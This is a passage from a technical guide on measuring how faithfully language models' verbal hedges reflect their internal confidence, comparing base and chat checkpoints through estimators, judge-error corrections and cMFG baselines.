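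The exact counts are uncertain. Elsewhere, the study gives 38 confident errors for the same Llama base checkpoint, and a breakdown by dataset adds up to 23. Its tables are also inconsistent about whether the chat version was more or less accurate than the base version, but all of them show confident errors increasing at least tenfold.

First-token entropy avoids the length problem, and the study treats it as a measure of commitment to the answer. That is reasonable when the answer is a bare name, but doubtful for Zephyr. Zephyr's answers run to 29 tokens or more and may well open with "The" regardless of the answer, so low first-token entropy may reflect only a predictable opening word.

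This probably explains an apparent conflict over SFT. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that SFT reduces first-token entropy in the Mistral series by 37%, which looks like a large rise in confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the meanings of repeated samples from closely related checkpoints and found that calibration after SFT was much closer to the base checkpoint's than to the DPO checkpoint's. The choice of estimate can evidently change which training stage appears responsible for the change in confidence. To avoid both problems, a researcher can give the two checkpoints the same opening, such as "The capital of Australia is", and compare the probabilities they give each candidate city.

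### The probability of "true"

A model can also judge an answer after giving it. The researcher puts the question and the answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and calculates

confidence = p("true") / [p("true") + p("false")]

The method works equally well for a name and a paragraph, because the length of the original answer has little direct effect. But it measures something slightly different, since the model now recognises an answer instead of producing one, and it may be better at one of these tasks than the other.

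A base checkpoint usually needs demonstrations to make the judgement, which exposes it to majority label bias. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used two true and two false examples to have models classify factual statements. It is sensible to use the same balance here and vary the order of the examples between prompts.

A chat checkpoint has a different bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it is more likely to call an answer true when the answer appears in the assistant's turn. For a fair comparison, the researcher should include the answer in the question for both checkpoints, without attributing it to anyone. The researcher should also remove any hedges from the answer, since the wording of "I think it is Canberra" could itself lower the judged probability.

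### Agreement among repeated samples

The worked examples so far estimate internal confidence from agreement among samples. Length and phrasing don't affect this estimate as long as the answers are grouped accurately, but it can still favour one checkpoint in at least three ways.

How non-answers are counted is the easiest choice to overlook. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) follows Yona and colleagues in defining confidence in a claim as the share of samples that do not contradict it. Suppose a chat checkpoint gives 8 samples of "Canberra", 4 of "Sydney" and 8 of "I don't know". "I don't know" does not contradict "Canberra", so confidence in Canberra is 16/20, or 0.80. A checkpoint can therefore look confident because it often declines to answer. Counting only matching answers gives 8/20, or 0.40, and leaving out the non-answers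 gives 8/12, or 0.67. The figure that leaves out non-answers is the best one to compare across checkpoints, with the share of non-answers reported next to it.

Using the same samples to choose an answer and measure confidence in it inflates the base checkpoint's confidence more than the chat checkpoint's. If five answers are equally likely, each has a true probability of 20%, but the most common answer in 20 samples will make up roughly 30% of them on average. A chat checkpoint that nearly always gives one answer has almost no such error, so the method understates how much more concentrated its answers are than the base checkpoint's. When preparing training data, Eikema and colleagues avoid this error by leaving the scored response out of the samples used to estimate its confidence. Measuring confidence on a separate batch of samples works equally well.

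Demonstrations can also affect agreement, so the samples should come from the same prompt as the response whose wording the researcher will score.

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate for any one question. If the true probability is 0.60, the standard error is about 0.11 with 20 samples and about 0.07 with 50.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, samples follow the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 every sample is identical, so every answer would appear to have a confidence of 1.

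Suppose a model gives one-token answers and assigns 0.60 to Canberra and 0.40 to Sydney. At a temperature of 0.5, it will answer Canberra 69% of the time. A researcher who samples the base checkpoint at 1.0 and the chat checkpoint at the lower temperature its developer recommends will therefore find the chat checkpoint's answers more concentrated, even if both checkpoints assign identical probabilities.

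*The Alignment Paradox* includes a temperature sweep on 1,000 confident errors from two chat checkpoints. The table gives the share of samples that repeated the original wrong answer.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B Instruct | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raises the Mistral checkpoint's agreement by 24 points with no change in the model. The sweep did not include base checkpoints, so it cannot show whether their agreement is more or less sensitive to temperature.

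The figures at T = 1.0 also look surprisingly low. These answers had a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95, so a three-token answer should recur in at least 0.95³, or 86%, of samples. A rate of 44% would be possible if many of the answers were around 16 tokens long, but the prompt asked for only a name. The decline with temperature is probably more reliable than the rates themselves. Comparing two estimates of confidence this way is a useful check on any study.

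The best primary setting is T = 1 for both checkpoints, with no top-p or top-k sampling. Top-p and top-k discard unlikely tokens, which would affect the base checkpoint more if its probabilities are more spread out. Some software applies a chat model's recommended settings by default, so the researcher should set temperature, top-p and top-k explicitly.

### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's answer from its activations, usually whether the answer is right. Probes are useful here because they do not depend on the wording of the output, but training a separate one for each checkpoint can hide a difference in confidence between them. A probe learns from right and wrong answers, so its average score tends to match the accuracy in its training data. If half of the answers in that data are right, the average score will be about 0.5 for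 both checkpoints, however overconfident one of them is.

Separate probes are still useful for measuring how much information about correctness the activations contain. *The Alignment Paradox* trained probes on Mistral 7B with 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, all given with high confidence. Probes on a late layer scored 0.809 in the checkpoint labelled base and 0.804 after ten rounds of DPO, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The information apparently survived, even though confident errors increased during training. "Base" may mean the chat checkpoint where DPO started, because the study found only 97 confident errors in the pretrained Mistral 7B.

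The alternative is to train a probe on one checkpoint and apply it to the other, which works only if both represent the relevant property in the same way. Du and colleagues tested this for several properties in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed a "truthfulness direction" for each checkpoint by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The base and post-trained directions were very similar, and the direction from either checkpoint could be used to change how the other classified a statement.

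The direction linked to refusing harmful requests did not transfer as well. A direction taken from a post-trained checkpoint worked in the base checkpoint, but one taken from the base checkpoint had limited success in the post-trained one. The pattern was reversed for factual knowledge, where activations from the base checkpoint nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained one, but post-trained activations often failed in the base checkpoint. This suggests that post-training adds new representations without discarding the old ones.

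Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons, which adjust how spread out a model's predictions are while barely favouring any particular token. The base and post-trained checkpoints had largely the same entropy neurons, so these could not explain the difference in confidence.

The result for truthfulness makes it reasonable to try a base probe on a chat checkpoint, but it does not validate the scores. The direction separates true statements from false ones in text the model reads, and confidence in an answer the model is about to give may work differently. Even if the direction is the same, the activations may have shifted along it, so that the same score corresponds to a confidence of 0.6 in one checkpoint and 0.8 in the other. The researcher should train a probe on each checkpoint and test each probe on both. If the transferred probe ranks answers well but its scores are all shifted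 up or down, it can support claims about which answers the model is more confident in, but not about how confident the model is.

### Choosing the reference checkpoint

A researcher can compare the decisiveness of a chat checkpoint's wording with either the chat checkpoint's internal confidence or the base checkpoint's. Suppose the base checkpoint answers "Canberra" in 12 of 20 samples and the chat checkpoint does so in 19 of 20, so their internal confidence in that answer is 0.60 and 0.95, respectively. Suppose also that the chat checkpoint's wording has a decisiveness of 0.95.

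The gap between the chat checkpoint's decisiveness and its own confidence is |0.95 − 0.95| = 0, so the answer's faithfulness is 1. The gap between that decisiveness and the base checkpoint's confidence is |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.35, which gives a faithfulness of 0.65. If the chat checkpoint had hedged enough to lower its decisiveness to 0.60, the two scores would be swapped.

Comparing the chat checkpoint's wording with its own confidence tests whether the wording describes the checkpoint's behaviour. Firm wording is accurate in this sense when a user who asked the question again would very probably get the same answer. Comparing the wording with the base checkpoint's confidence tests how much of the doubt present after pretraining still reaches the reader. The second comparison can reveal a change that the first can't, because training may remove doubt from both the chat checkpoint's probabilities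 and its wording.

The two are connected by a simple sum:

decisiveness − base confidence = (decisiveness − chat confidence) + (chat confidence − base confidence)

In the example, the gap is 0.35 = 0 + 0.35. The wording part is 0, so the whole gap comes from sharpening. The two parts can also have opposite signs and partly cancel. If base confidence is 0.60, chat confidence is 0.90 and decisiveness is 0.70, the gap is 0.10 = −0.20 + 0.30. The total is small even though confidence rose by 0.30, because the chat model's wording understates its confidence by 0.20.

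Both references must be for the same answer. If the chat checkpoint's answer is "Sydney" and that answer appeared in 3 of 20 samples from the base checkpoint, the base reference is 0.15, even if the base checkpoint's confidence in "Canberra" was 0.60.

Most comparisons of faithfulness should mainly measure each checkpoint's expressed uncertainty against its own confidence, since that is how faithfulness is defined. A study that claims post-training suppresses doubt should also report the chat version's score against the base version's confidence.

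### Whether sharpening is a loss of uncertainty

The move from 0.60 to 0.95 could be described as a loss of uncertainty, partly because the base checkpoint's uncertainty was often informative. If answers with a confidence of 0.60 are right about 60% of the time, a reader can learn something from the spread among them. A chat checkpoint with the same accuracy but a confidence of 0.95 no longer provides that information.

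Accuracy does not seem to require such high confidence either. Hu and colleagues blended the weights of base and chat checkpoints in different proportions. On GPQA, one blend of Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base checkpoint and 29.1% for the chat checkpoint. The blend was also far better calibrated than the chat checkpoint, with an ECE of 0.065 compared with 0.320. In the Gemma models, however, moving towards the base checkpoint made the blend worse at following instructions.

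The spread of a base checkpoint's answers, like its hedges, may partly reflect what people write rather than the model's own doubt. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may sometimes answer "Sydney" because many people believe that. Post-training would then replace a mixture of possible authors with one assistant who gives the best answer. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge a related limit to their result, since they would expect base models to behave differently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

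The information may also survive in the order of the confidence levels. If post-training moves confidence from 0.60 to 0.95 on some questions and from 0.80 to 0.99 on others, the order is intact, and a simple correction could restore calibration. An estimate loses the information only when questions that used to have different levels end up at the same one. *The Alignment Paradox* shows that whether this happens can depend on which estimate is used. Among chat answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance, with scores of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3 8B. The entropy of the model's final predictions did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

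Testing whether the chat checkpoint's extra confidence is justified requires a group of questions. Suppose that on 100 questions the base checkpoint's confidence is about 0.60 and the chat checkpoint's is about 0.95. If the chat checkpoint gets 60 right, its extra confidence has no basis in accuracy. If it gets 95 right, the extra confidence is justified. Until a study has made this check, "sharpening" is the better word. "Loss of uncertainty" is appropriate when accuracy has not kept up and the chat checkpoint's confidence has also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

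### What to measure

Every arm should have at least two estimates of internal confidence that are likely to fail in different ways. Agreement among samples is a good main estimate because it applies to free text and matches the definition of internal confidence. The probability the model assigns to "true" is a useful second estimate because it does not depend on sampling. For questions with short answers, the probabilities of candidates after a shared opening also work well. If one estimate shows that hedges have become less faithful and the other does not, the result depends on the measurement, and the report should give both results.

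A temperature sweep, such as 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, shows whether the difference between the checkpoints persists across settings. To see what kind of change took place, the researcher can find the temperature at which the chat checkpoint's average confidence equals the base checkpoint's at 1.0, then compare the two question by question. A close match suggests that post-training mostly rescaled the probabilities. If only the averages match, post-training also changed which questions the model is sure about. At high temperatures, the researcher needs to track the share of unusable answers, because incoherent text also lowers agreement.

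Confidence can stay the same while the answers change, so the researcher should also measure how far the distribution of answers has moved. Eikema and colleagues needed such a measure for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a chat model to hedge according to the agreement among its own samples while leaving the answers alone. They drew 20 answers to each question from the model before this training and 20 from the model after it, pooled all 40, and grouped them by meaning. They then calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

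distance = ½ Σ |share before − share after|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. Suppose that, in 20 samples each, the base checkpoint answers Canberra 12 times, Sydney 5 times and Melbourne 3 times, and the chat checkpoint answers Canberra 19 times and Sydney once. The distance is ½ × (7 + 4 + 3)/20 = 0.35. If the base checkpoint instead answers Canberra 12 times and Melbourne 8 times, and the chat checkpoint answers Sydney 12 times and Melbourne 8 times, both have a confidence of 0.60 in their most frequent answer, but the distance is 0.60 because those answers differ.

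Even two batches of answers from the same model will differ somewhat by chance. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the distance between two batches of 20 will be about 0.12 on average. Comparing a second batch from the base checkpoint with the first gives the baseline, and only a distance clearly above it shows that the chat checkpoint's answers have changed. If the distance is close to the baseline on most questions, a change in faithfulness probably comes from the wording. If it is large, the two models differ in what they answer as well as in how they phrase it.

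## Scoring the wording of answers in both checkpoints

A researcher can compare how sure two checkpoints sound by searching their answers for phrases on a set list, having another language model judge the wording, or asking people to rate it. Researchers have mostly developed these methods on text from chat models, so the methods may work less well on base model answers.

Base answers may run on, break off or read like forum posts or encyclopaedia entries, while chat answers may contain stock polite phrases, general caveats or refusals. If a scoring tool mis-scores one model's answers more often than the other's, it can show a difference in hedging where there is none, or hide a real one.

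### Marker lists

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues built their lists of strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) and hedges (phrases that express doubt) from the models' own responses. They wrote search patterns for the phrases they found and checked 100 random results by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were right more than 90% of the time, and ended up with 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges. If they checked only text that the patterns had matched, the 90% figure does not measure how many hedges the patterns missed.

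They warn that other researchers may need to adapt the lists to different content, and base output is an example. The most common hedges they report from chat models include "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain". A base checkpoint imitating an encyclopaedia is more likely to write "is thought to be", and one imitating a forum might write "IIRC" (if I recall correctly). A list without these phrases would undercount the base checkpoint's hedges.

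False matches may be the bigger problem in chat answers. The second most common hedge, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", may introduce a refusal. "It is possible" may introduce advice, as in "It is possible to check this online". "Seems unlikely" may describe an option the model is rejecting, which makes its chosen answer sound firmer. Negation can also cause false matches, because the hedge "not completely certain" contains the strengthener "completely certain".

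A language model can find uncertainty markers more flexibly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to find them. In 300 samples checked by hand, 97% of the markers Gemini found were real, and it missed none. But the responses came from chat models told to use at most one marker per sentence, which probably made the markers easier to find than they would be in base model output.

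### Judge models

Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra to extract each claim from a response and score the claim's decisiveness, guided by examples in the prompt. In one example, a claim introduced by "I think" scores 0.8. In another, the response names two possible episodes of a television series, and each scores 0.5.

To check the judge, the researchers added phrases such as "Highly likely" to 100 model answers. They compared its average score for each phrase with the probabilities people gave such phrases in a survey, and the two generally agreed. This shows that the judge scores common phrases much as people do, but not that it can find the right hedge in untidy text.

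Some of the printed chat answers are hard to classify. One begins "As of my last update", which could be a real hedge or just a habit. Another expresses doubt about which "Right Now" the user means, so the doubt concerns the question more than the answer. Base checkpoints probably write such phrases less often, so counting them as hedges would mainly raise the chat checkpoint's hedging rate.

A judge's own knowledge can also affect its scores. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten language models sentences saying that a named person believed a statement to be "likely", "doubtful" and so on, and asked them to estimate how probable that person thought the statement was. Seven of the ten read the phrases much as people did. However, their estimates differed systematically between true and false statements, much more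 than people's did.

If a judge scores the same wording higher when the answer is true, the comparison will be biased when the two checkpoints differ in accuracy. Suppose a judge scores "I think" at 0.80 before a true answer and 0.65 before a false one, and both checkpoints begin every answer with "I think". A base checkpoint with 60% accuracy would average 0.74, and a chat checkpoint with 80% accuracy would average 0.77. Replacing each answer with a placeholder before scoring, as in "I think it is X", should remove most of this bias.

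### Human ratings

The survey that Yona and colleagues used covers only 18 phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a much more varied set. They had four chat models write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, then sampled 10,000 of the answers. Crowd workers rated how confident each answer sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer.

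To filter the ratings, the researchers identified workers who followed the instruction to score refusals at 0, then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average for each confidence level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Only 1,622 answers had the required three or more remaining ratings, and 64 of those answers came from the highest confidence level.

The filtering makes readers look more consistent than they are. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

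They used the 1,622 answers to compare automatic methods for scoring wording. The table gives each method's typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Method | Typical error, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the prompt from Yona and colleagues | 17 |
| GPT-5 with a short prompt asking how confident the sentence sounds | 14 |
| Small model trained on the confidence levels requested from the chat models | 9 |
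| Small model trained on human ratings | 7 |

The first result may be unfairly poor because the two studies score refusals in opposite ways. Under the prompt from Yona and colleagues, a refusal scores 1.0, while the crowd workers had to score it 0. The test set contains 11 answers from the "completely uncertain" level, which consists of refusals. If the judge and the workers differed by the full 100 points on all 11, those answers would account for about 68 of the mean squared error of 278. Without them, the typical error would be about 14.5, close to that of the short prompt.

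The small models had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of sentences as the test set. Chat models wrote all of those sentences, so the small models' errors may not be as low on base model output.

The score given to refusals can also distort a comparison of checkpoints. If 12 of 100 responses are refusals and the rest have an average decisiveness of 0.90, the overall average is 0.91 when refusals score 1 and 0.79 when they score 0. A refusal makes no claim, so it should have no decisiveness score. Yona and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving refusals out of their results.

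### The score for a plain statement

Plain statements are often the most common kind of answer, so their score has a large effect on the average. Zhou and colleagues tested how people read them by showing 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening of an AI's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on 86.3% of replies that were plain statements, 89.4% of those with strengtheners and 9.5% of those with hedges.

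Between these extremes, participants relied on "I believe it's" 64% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I think it's" 44%.

A plain statement should therefore score close to a strengthener. But a reliance rate of 86.3% does not mean a decisiveness of 0.863, because if every reader thought an answer was 70% likely to be true and relied on anything above 50%, the reliance rate would be 100%. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, five people rated a plain statement between 70 and 85, averaging 78, while a sentence beginning "I'm positive" averaged 90.

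Scoring plain statements at 1.0 is a simple convention, but the researcher should repeat the analysis with a lower value such as 0.8. Suppose the base checkpoint makes plain statements in 90% of its answers and the chat checkpoint in 60%, and every hedged answer scores 0.6. With plain statements at 1.0, the averages are 0.96 and 0.84. With plain statements at 0.8, they are 0.78 and 0.72, so the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06.

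Bare answers and full sentences can share the same score because participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, whether the wording was "(A)" or "The answer is (A)". A shared score is convenient because the base checkpoint often gives the short form and the chat checkpoint the long one.

These readings come from people with no experience of the system. In another experiment, participants learned after each round whether the AI had been right. When its wording was a reliable guide, after about 20 rounds they relied on answers with strengtheners 99% of the time and answers with hedges about 1% of the time. A decisiveness score therefore describes how people read an answer before they know the system's record.

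### Whether a marker keeps one meaning

The simplest way to score hedges is to assign each one a fixed number, such as 0.8 for "I think" and 0.4 for "possibly". Two studies tested whether models use each hedge consistently enough for a fixed score to describe its meaning in their answers.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* calculated the accuracy of the answers containing each marker, for seven models on seven datasets. A marker's accuracy on one part of a dataset predicted its accuracy on another part fairly well, with an average calibration error of 8.2%, but the error was 17.7% between datasets. The markers' rankings also varied between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A marker's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset.

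*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* similarly analyzed the internal confidence behind each marker, for 13 models on 11 datasets. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 between datasets. The order of the markers seemed more stable, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.90, but the analysis counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Most models seem to distinguish hedged answers from unhedged ones more consistently than one hedge from another.

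Neither study compared base and chat checkpoints. But if a marker's meaning shifts between datasets within one checkpoint, it could easily shift between checkpoints too.

A fixed table is suitable for both checkpoints if its numbers come from readers. Decisiveness depends on how readers interpret the words, so the same words should get the same score whichever checkpoint wrote them. If the chat checkpoint writes "possibly" at a higher internal confidence than the base checkpoint does, that difference is a finding about the models, and the table should not adjust for it. But a table based on one checkpoint's accuracy or internal confidence should not be used for the other.

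To see whether each checkpoint has its own consistent way of matching markers to confidence, the researcher can calculate the average internal confidence behind each marker, separately for each checkpoint, on the same dataset. This needs a lot of data. Both studies limited their main marker analyses to markers that appeared at least ten times. A base checkpoint that hedges in 5% of 1,000 answers produces 50 hedged answers, and if these are spread evenly over six phrases, none appears ten times.

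### A procedure for both checkpoints

1. Cut every output by the same rule, as described earlier, before anyone scores it.
2. Extract the answer and any words that qualify it. Before looking at the results, decide how to treat phrases such as "As of my last update" and doubts about the question itself.
3. Replace the answer with X and remove chat markers and formatting. Keep the hedge exactly as the checkpoint wrote it.
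4. Shuffle the extracts from all arms together and score them with one judge and one prompt, without revealing their source. Style may still give the source away, so it is worth asking human raters to guess it for a small sample.
5. Have people label a random sample of about 200 outputs from each arm. They should work from the whole output after cutting, because an error in extraction is invisible to someone who sees only the extract. At least two people should label each output, and the report should state how often they agreed.
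6. Compare the human labels with the tool's results separately for each arm, and correct each arm for its own errors.

A marker list makes a useful second tool, provided that the researcher has added phrases found in the output of both checkpoints.

### Correcting for unequal judge error

The labelled samples provide two figures for each arm. Sensitivity is the share of truly hedged answers that the judge marks as hedged, and specificity is the share of unhedged answers that it marks as unhedged. The observed hedging rate includes correctly marked hedges and false alarms:

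observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for judge models.

Suppose both checkpoints truly hedge in 30% of answers, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for chat answers but only 0.70 for base answers, because it misses hedges in forum and encyclopaedia styles. The observed rates are then

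- base: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 24.5%
- chat: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32%

The chat checkpoint appears to hedge 7.5 points more often, although the true rates are equal. The correction recovers the true rate in both arms:

- base: (0.245 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.195 / 0.65 = 30%
- chat: (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 30%

Each arm needs its own sensitivity and specificity. If the researcher used the average sensitivity of 0.825 for both, the corrected rates would be 25.2% and 34.8%, and the false difference would grow from 7.5 points to 9.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies shared calibration as a source of systematic bias in model comparisons, especially when the denominator of the correction formula is small.

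A small denominator also makes the corrected rate less precise. Suppose that in each arm the judge scores 1,000 answers and people label a separate random sample of 200. The standard error of the corrected rate, including uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, is about 4.0 points for the base checkpoint and 2.4 for the chat checkpoint. With the 200 human labels alone, it would be 3.2 points in either arm. For the base checkpoint, it would therefore be better to use the human labels alone or to improve the judge first. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing which kinds of answers to label.

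When hedges are rare, specificity matters most. If a base checkpoint with plain demonstrations truly hedges in 3% of answers, the same judge would mark about 7% as hedged, and roughly 70% of those would be false alarms. The corrected rate can be negative if the observed rate falls below 5%. When hedges are this rare, having people check every answer the judge marks and a random sample of the rest is more reliable.

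The formula applies only to yes-or-no labels. For decisiveness scores, the researcher can subtract from each arm's scores the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings in that arm. This corrects the arm's average but leaves errors in the scores of individual answers. The results of Belem and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors may also differ between right and wrong answers. A researcher who reports hedging separately for these two groups should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each.

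## Computing faithfulness so that the two scores can be compared

The simplest summary of a checkpoint's faithfulness is the mean score over all its answers, which Yona and colleagues call mean faithful generation (MFG).

As the earlier Gemma 3 example showed, the mean is a poor way to compare a base checkpoint with a chat checkpoint. If both always answer without hedging, the mean rises with internal confidence even when the answers are identical.

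### Averaging over levels of confidence

cMFG removes this effect by comparing answers at the same level of confidence:

1. Sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.
2. Calculate the mean faithfulness of the answers in each bin.
3. Average the ten results, giving every bin the same weight however many answers it contains.

The result estimates what the mean would be if the checkpoint's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The made-up example below uses five bins to save space and a smaller rise in confidence so that no bin is empty. Each checkpoint answers 1,000 questions and always uses plain statements.

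| Average confidence in the bin | Base answers | Chat answers | Faithfulness of a plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 120 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 810 | 0.9 |

The plain mean is 0.60 for the base checkpoint and 0.84 for the chat checkpoint. The conditional score is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5 = 0.50 for both, as it should be for two checkpoints with the same habit. But the conditional score gives the chat checkpoint's 10 least confident answers as much weight as its 810 most confident ones, so a few odd answers can change it noticeably.

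### Published scores

In 2024, Yona and colleagues used cMFG to test five GPT and Gemini models on Natural Questions and on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works. Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets in *MetaFaith* (2025). They also wrote "metacognitive" prompts, which encourage a model to reflect on its uncertainty or describe the model as good at sensing that uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues used cMFG to test Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the training method described earlier.

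| Study | Condition | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | No request for hedges | 0.52–0.57 |
| Yona and colleagues | Instruction to hedge, with or without demonstrations | 0.51–0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | Chat models, no request for hedges, averaged over ten datasets | 0.36–0.54 |
| Liu and colleagues | Chat models, best simple prompt for each dataset, averaged over ten datasets | 0.50–0.62 |
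| Liu and colleagues | Metacognitive prompts with examples of hedges, four models on PopQA | 0.63–0.75 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Before fine-tuning, no request for hedges, PopQA | 0.52–0.53 |
| Eikema and colleagues | After fine-tuning with hedges worked into the sentence, PopQA | 0.71–0.79 |

The 0.70 in the second row came from Gemini Ultra on PopQA with an instruction to hedge. When the prompt also contained demonstrations, the same model scored only 0.53 there. Small differences between studies mean little, because the studies used different judges. Liu and colleagues found that decisiveness scores from the 2024 set-up correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings on 300 rewritten answers, compared with 0.67 for their own set-up.

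Yona and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. All the models in the table are chat models. In Eikema and colleagues' tables, "Base" means a chat model before their fine-tuning, not a pretrained base checkpoint.

### How well constant hedging scores

A cMFG of 0.70 looks like clear progress from 0.50, but a checkpoint can reach it without matching its hedges to its confidence at all. Suppose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every answer has the same decisiveness d. Answers with a confidence below d contribute d²/2 to the average gap, and answers above it contribute (1 − d)²/2. Therefore

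cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

| Decisiveness of every answer | Expected cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (always plain) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A checkpoint that puts "possibly" in front of every answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, scores 0.75. If the base checkpoint always answers plainly and the chat checkpoint always adds "possibly", post-training appears to have improved faithfulness by 0.25, although neither checkpoint's wording shows which answers it is unsure about.

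Yona and colleagues described 0.5 as the baseline for always answering decisively and for answering "at a random level of decisiveness", two strategies that ignore confidence. Always answering decisively does have an expected score of 0.5. Random decisiveness does too if the level is always either 0 or 1, but if the level is drawn uniformly from the whole range, the expected score is 2/3.

Later papers repeated the baseline and sometimes broadened it. In 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that 0.5 corresponds to decisiveness that is independent of confidence. They also warned that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal", yet such a model can score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. The lowest possible score is 0.25, which requires decisiveness to be 1 whenever confidence is below 0.5 and 0 whenever it is above. Eikema and colleagues called 0.5 the worst case and 0 the score for decisiveness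 that is inverted with respect to confidence, but a checkpoint whose decisiveness is exactly 1 minus its confidence scores 0.5, the same as one that always answers plainly.

A model that answered every question with a decisiveness of about 0.72 would match Gemini Ultra's published faithfulness score of 0.70. Gemini Ultra did not hedge every answer equally, but Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between its decisiveness and its confidence, so much of its gain over 0.50 may come simply from hedging more.

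The same doubt applies to the 0.75 that metacognitive prompts reached. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tried a prompt of this kind on four models and calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge. These averages moved closer together in all four models. For example, their relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The hedges therefore became less informative about confidence under a kind of prompt known to raise cMFG.

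Scores above 0.75 are stronger evidence because, if all ten bins contain answers, no strategy that ignores confidence should do better than about 0.75. The 0.79 that Eikema and colleagues reached therefore indicates that hedges follow confidence to some extent. A high score also requires a model to describe many of its answers as improbable, because half of the bins are for confidence below 0.5. In their results, one fine-tuned model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of PopQA questions, as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Such an answer can be faithful, but a user who wanted a name might find it unhelpful.

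### Subtracting a shuffled baseline

The best way to correct for constant hedging is to compare each checkpoint's score with the score it gets when its hedging is shuffled. The researcher keeps every answer's internal confidence, reassigns the decisiveness scores at random across questions, recalculates cMFG, and averages the result over perhaps 1,000 shuffles. This average is what the checkpoint would score from its overall amount of hedging alone. Subtracting it from the real score leaves the part that comes from hedging in the right places.

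The next table applies this to six simple strategies, again with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1. The slope comes from a linear regression of decisiveness on confidence, and the rank correlation measures whether more confident answers also sound more decisive.

| Strategy | cMFG | Shuffled | Difference | Slope | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
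| Always 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
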